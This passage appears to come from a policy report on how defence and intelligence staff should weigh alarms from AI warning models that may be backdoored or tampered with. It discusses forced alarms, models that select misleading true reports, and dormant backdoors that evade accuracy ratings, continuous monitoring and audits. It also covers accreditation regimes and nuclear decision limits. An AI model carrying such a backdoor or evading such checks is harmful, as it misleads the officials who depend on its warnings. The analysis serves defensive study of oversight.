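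A better answer begins with the judgement and then gives the grounds:

> An attack within the next month is likely (55–75%); last month we called it a remote chance. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on an alarm from one AI model, and cloud has hidden the border from our satellites for a week. We use the model to choose which of 5,000 daily reports our analysts read first. We have not approved it for ruling out an attack, so the lack of an alarm on other days should not reassure you. Our analysts read the 12 reports behind this alarm and found that the model had summarised them accurately, but they have not read every report it left out. Our engineers confirmed this morning that the model file has not changed since we approved it in November. They also repeated the contractor's training and got the same result. A separate team scanned the model and found no hidden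 behaviour, but its scanner cannot detect every kind. Nobody in government has examined the data on which the supplier first trained the model, so for that stage we rely on the supplier's assurances. With advice from counter-intelligence, we put the chance that somebody forced this alarm at 1% to 2%. If somebody did, the alarm is not evidence of an attack, and an attack is still a remote chance (5% or less). We expect satellite pictures on Thursday. An attack is almost certain if they show armoured columns near the border, and unlikely if they show none. This statement expires at noon on Friday, or immediately if the supplier reports a break-in or anyone changes the model.

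The likelihoods come from the same odds calculation as before. The probability of an attack is 61% if the chance of a forced alarm is 1%, and about 55% if it is 2%, so "likely" is correct at both ends of the range, though only just at 2%. If the 1% figure is right, columns in the satellite pictures would raise the probability to 96%, and their absence would lower it to about 25%.

Reading the 12 reports shows that the model didn't invent anything, but not that it selected them fairly. An attacker could force an alarm by having the model select a dozen true but alarming reports and leave out the hundred that explain them. The staff therefore tells the minister about the reports it hasn't read as well as the ones it has.

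The statement also separates what the ministry checked from what it took on trust. If the supplier later admits to a break-in, the minister will know straight away which part of the argument no longer holds. If the statement were only "tested and secure", everyone would first have to find out what the tests had covered.

If a minister has only one page for the whole crisis, the first two paragraphs can stand alone, provided that the sentence about a forced alarm goes with them. Without it, the minister would know that confidence is low but not that the likelihood could drop from 61% to 5%. The details of the scan can go in an annex. A ministry may also want to restrict circulation of the full version, since a list of what nobody has checked would be useful to the neighbour.

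A 61% chance of attack is a serious warning even if confidence is low and the figure might change on Thursday, so the minister should not ignore it. Low confidence mainly affects the value of waiting. If the minister can put reserves on notice now with little expense or disruption and decide on a full call-up after the satellite pass, the statement gives good reason to do that. If waiting until Thursday would be too late, the minister has to act on the likelihood as it stands.

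The statement has an expiry date because both the evidence and the system will change. By Friday, the satellite pictures will have either strengthened or undermined the judgement. Approval of the model can last longer, perhaps the three months in the assurance case, but it should also end whenever somebody changes the weights, the template or the search tool. ODNI already requires US agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected AI changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. A ministry could ask its supplier for the same notice and use the time to repeat its checks, so that a new statement is ready before the old one expires.

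## How officials use these statements and who may certify

The warning staff's statement will help the minister only if the minister understands it as the staff meant it. Someone must also have approved the model for this use, and the minister needs to know who did and what they examined.

### An exercise with 16 senior officials

Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 British analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a fictional threat to an election and received outputs from an invented but plausible AI classifier.

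They questioned this intelligence much more than officials usually question other sources. They wanted other sources to corroborate it, and they were more willing to trust AI to detect an event than to explain its cause. They thought its outputs could justify an investigation, but they would not take high-stakes action based on those outputs alone.

That is roughly how a minister should treat the warning model's alarm. But the officials' caution came partly from unfamiliarity with AI. One admitted to knowing too little about it to feel able to decide, and those with technical knowledge led the discussion while others dropped out of parts of it. In a real crisis, whoever speaks most fluently about AI could have too much influence. Hughes and colleagues recommend short expert briefings just before such meetings, with technical details in an optional annex.

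The exercise had few participants and one scenario, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, which show up with use, but a year of use gives no evidence about whether a system has a dormant backdoor.

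### A rating that misses tampering

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to pass technical doubts up to the minister. Analysts would start with many measurements, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into a "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose a likelihood term and explain their confidence in it.

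If the warning model had caught 90% of past attacks and performed steadily for a year, it would get a good rating, but so would a copy with a backdoor that the neighbour is saving for a single day. The analysts may have known that nobody in government had examined the supplier's training data, but a rating based only on accuracy and consistency leaves that out. The researchers did not design the rating to detect tampering, which they left to future work.

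Integrity should limit the overall rating, just as the chance of a forced alarm limits how much any alarm can prove. The staff could rule that the overall rating may never be higher than the integrity rating. Averaging integrity in as a third score wouldn't solve the problem, because two high scores could hide a low one.

### Trusting a machine too much

Other experiments have found that people trust AI too readily. In 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test training, but it suggests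 that a basic briefing could move a minister from too little trust to too much. A briefing should therefore include cases where the model was wrong.

In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A long, well-argued summary from the warning model therefore needs as much checking as a short one.

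Standard wording does not guarantee consistent interpretation. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for a US national laboratory, describes a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues that compared words with visual displays for showing probability. Intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between words than between displays, but they interpreted every format inconsistently. The staff should therefore ask the minister's office how it interpreted words such as "likely".

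Officials do seem to take account of the reasons behind a confidence rating. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser reported that national security professionals judged risky decisions differently depending on whether they were told about the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion or how far new information might change the estimate. That supports telling the minister that satellite pictures will arrive on Thursday, not just that confidence is low.

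The word "certified" can also mislead. Dreslin and Baweja cite interviews with 12 expert decision-makers suggesting that certification raises novices' trust in AI but can lower experts' trust if they see it as marketing. A certificate may therefore have the most influence on readers who are least able to judge what it covers.

People can also misread a system that is working properly. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the official investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing.

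### Certification, accreditation and risk acceptance

Three separate acts can stand behind the word "approved", and different people should perform them:

- Certification is an examiner's statement that a system met stated requirements. For the warning model, the ministry's engineers or an outside laboratory would do this.
- Accreditation is an official's formal decision that staff may use the system for a stated purpose. The ministry's chief information officer might accredit the model for ordering reports, but not for ruling out an attack.
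- Risk acceptance is a decision to live with the doubts that remain. It belongs to whoever will answer for the consequences.

One official often accredits a system and accepts its technical risks with a single signature. That works when the worst outcome is a broken network. But a chief information officer can't accept the risk of mobilising against a neighbour because of an alarm that an attacker forced the system to raise, since only the minister has the authority to mobilise.

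Audit firms use "accreditation" differently, to mean that an independent body has checked the auditor's own competence. Hughes and colleagues propose something like both kinds of accreditation. Every AI system used in intelligence assessment would have to meet minimum standards, while each organisation would decide whether a system suits a particular problem and have its own approval process accredited. In April 2024, they reported that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI.

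### What current rules examine

In the United States, Directive 505 makes each intelligence agency responsible for approving and periodically auditing its own AI. ODNI wants every model in a central registry, which would help trace a bad one. Agencies may waive minimum risk practices, but must report each waiver within three days. They may test their own models by attacking them if their chief AI officer approves, but the directive doesn't require this or specify any test for backdoors or poisoned data. The directive dates from January 2025 and, like ODNI's other policies, is under review.

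The Pentagon calls its accreditation decision an "authority to operate". The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* gives the people who prepare these decisions guidance on risks specific to AI, but each part of the department can choose how to meet the underlying requirements. Sivesind (2025) reported in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* that a new scheme would replace periodic checks with continuous, automated ones. The change was still in progress when the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described it in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

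Continuous monitoring should catch a model file that changes after approval, but probably not a backdoor that was already in the file when it was approved. The Department of War, as it now calls itself, says the new scheme also reuses assessments across systems. This saves time, but if one assessment misses a backdoor, the error carries over to every system that relies on that assessment.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* describes a section of the fiscal 2026 defence law in which Congress orders a security framework for AI the Pentagon acquires. That framework would be the natural place to require tests for tampering. Another section required a review of how the department secures AI, with findings due by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. But in July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification for contractors.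 The certification mainly protects secrets, but weaker security at a contractor also makes tampering easier.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, announced a pilot scheme in June 2024 to accredit AI models used in that work. It promised a standard way to evaluate models and manage their risks. The stated aims were quality, trustworthiness and faster adoption, so anyone who receives an accredited model should ask whether the examiners also looked for backdoors. They should also ask whether the pilot has become a permanent requirement.

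In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence moved from traditional security accreditation to Secure by Design, which makes the people who run each programme answerable for its cyber security. JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI and sends the riskiest proposals to higher levels, up to ministers. This puts the decision to accept risk at the right level, provided ministers are told what has not been tested.

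### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls cover dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that break into other systems. Mascellino lists no check for poisoned data or for changes to the weights by an intruder or employee.

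According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Minimum internal standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against.

Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, as would the auditor who makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The omissions still matter, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different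 quality. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a good auditor may struggle.

| Arrangement | Does it test for compromise? | Who pays the examiner? | What forces a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 | It names no such test, but requires provenance records | The agency using the model | Periodic audits and performance tests, at intervals the agency sets |
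| Pentagon authorisation | It tests system security, with optional guidance on AI | The department | Changes that continuous monitoring detects |
| NGA accreditation | Not among the aims announced in 2024 | NGA | None announced in 2024 |
| UK defence rules | Each programme decides through its risk assessment | The programme that wants the system | Reviews during the system's life |
| White House accord | Not among the listed controls | The company under audit | Nothing fixed |

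In every row, an organisation that wants to use or sell the model pays the examiner. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, shows why this matters. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

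A ministry could copy most of this. A central government fund could pay for examinations, somebody outside the programme could choose the examiner, and a second team could repeat a few of the tests. The contract should also list the events that end an approval.

### Whether slow adoption is the greater danger

Extra checks take time, and the Pentagon's leaders think their department has been too slow. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) recounts how they made their case in three memoranda on 9 January 2026 and a speech by Hegseth three days later. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes obstacles in testing and authorisation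 as "operational risks" and promises to remove them. The department also wants the newest models within 30 days of public release, according to LexBlog.

Adopting AI slowly carries risks, because an enemy that adopts it faster may see and act sooner, and a staff without it may miss a warning. Slow approval isn't necessarily careful. CSET's *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University study, finds that the first half of the military's software approval process causes the most delay and that more than a decade of reform has barely changed it. The military could reduce that delay without cutting any tests.

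Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the new policy measures success by how fast the department deploys AI rather than by whether the AI works reliably. The department's own position is also hard to keep consistent. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report Emil Michael's view that the department has used too little AI, but Michael also warned that Anthropic's models might contain hidden backdoors. A 30-day deadline leaves little time to look for backdoors in any company's models.

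The Cipher Brief takes a position between the two, arguing that agencies should keep adopting AI but prove that they can test and monitor it before they expand its use in operations. How long the proof should take depends on the use. Suppose the current warning model misses 10% of attacks and a new version misses 5%. If x is the chance that the neighbour has arranged for the new version to stay silent, its real miss rate is

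x + (1 − x) × 0.05

This exceeds 10% once x is above about 5%. If the staff thinks the neighbour may well have reached the supplier, it should keep the old version while it checks the new one, as long as the checks could find the tampering and the old version is sound. Hardly any adversary would bother to tamper with a model that tidies emails, so the staff should adopt the better version quickly.

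### Matching the evidence to the decision

The minister doesn't need the same confidence in the model for every decision. Let p be the probability of an attack, a the harm that an action causes if no attack is coming, and b the harm it prevents if one is. Acting is better than not acting when pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which means

p > a/(a + b)

The figures below are invented, but they show how the threshold rises with the harm that a mistake would do.

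| Action | Harm if no attack is coming (a) | Harm prevented if one is (b) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put reserves on notice | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Call up the reserves | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Strike first | 900 | 100 | 90% |

After the model's alarm, the probability of an attack is 61% if there is a 1% chance that somebody forced the alarm, and 29% if there is a 10% chance. The minister should put the reserves on notice in either case, since even the analysts' original estimate of 5% would be enough to justify it. A first strike isn't justified in either case, even setting aside whether it would be legal. Whether to call up the reserves depends on which estimate of tampering is right, so the ministry should pay for better evidence about the model to make that decision.

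An action the minister can reverse needs less evidence. If the ministry could send the reservists home after three days at little cost, the harm from a mistaken call-up might fall from 40 to 10. The threshold would drop to 10/70, or about 14%, so even 29% would justify a call-up. However, the neighbour might respond by mobilising its own army, and sending the reservists home wouldn't necessarily undo that.

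Time also changes the answer. Suppose that the probability of an attack within the month is 61%, that it is equally likely on any day, and that satellite pictures will arrive in three days. On the table's figures, calling up the reserves now has an expected benefit of

0.61 × 60 − 0.39 × 40 = 21

Waiting for the pictures, and calling up the reserves only if they show armoured columns, has an expected benefit of about 26, because the minister avoids most mistaken call-ups and runs only a small risk that the attack comes first. If the same 61% applied to the next seven days, the benefit of waiting would fall to about 16, and the minister should act now. When there is less time, weaker evidence is enough to justify an action the country can survive getting wrong, but not a first strike, since a mistaken strike is worse than the attack it was meant to prevent.

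### Limits on nuclear decisions

A president might have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, which would cause enormous harm and could not be reversed. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an incoming nuclear attack is 1%, and the president wants to be 99% sure before responding. The evidence would have to multiply the odds of an attack by 99 × 99, or about 9,800. A model's alarm could do that alone only if the chance that somebody had forced the alarm were below about 0.01%, even if the model never made an ordinary mistake. The most reassuring scan result worked out earlier left a 0.02% chance of compromise, even assuming that the scanner could detect every kind of compromise.

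On a quiet night, the chance of an attack might be one in a million. The alarm would then have to multiply the odds by a million just to make an attack as likely as not. No existing inspection could show that the risk of a forced alarm was small enough for that. This is a strong argument for never basing a launch on an AI system's output alone.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. US defence law for fiscal 2025 adds that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

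These commitments cover who decides, but a president who decides personally could still rely on a compromised model's alarm. Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue more generally in *Trust in AI* that insisting on human control is no longer enough to build trust in military AI. A stronger rule would also require confirmation from sensors whose data reaches the president's advisers without passing through any AI model, like the satellites and radars that exposed NORAD's false alarm in June 1980.

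Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly reply that a good model might detect a real launch sooner and give the president more time, and that a simple faulty chip caused the 1980 alarm. The rule would still let officers use a model to decide where to look, as long as its output never counted as the confirmation.

In 2017, the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained how secret cyberattacks on nuclear command systems could lead to war. A state can show its missiles to deter an enemy, but it can't reveal that it has broken into the enemy's command system without losing its access. The victim therefore overestimates its forces and may refuse to back down, while the intruder expects it to give way. The same could happen if one state had secretly stopped the other's warning model from raising alarms.

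A leader who does suspect tampering may make the opposite mistake. If the model stops responding during a crisis, the leader may assume that the enemy has disabled it before an attack, and feel pressure to strike before losing the chance. The cause might only be a faulty update. Governments can reduce this danger by regularly practising with the model switched off. Commanders would then know which sensors they still had and how long decisions took without AI, and would have less reason to treat the loss of one system as the start of a war.
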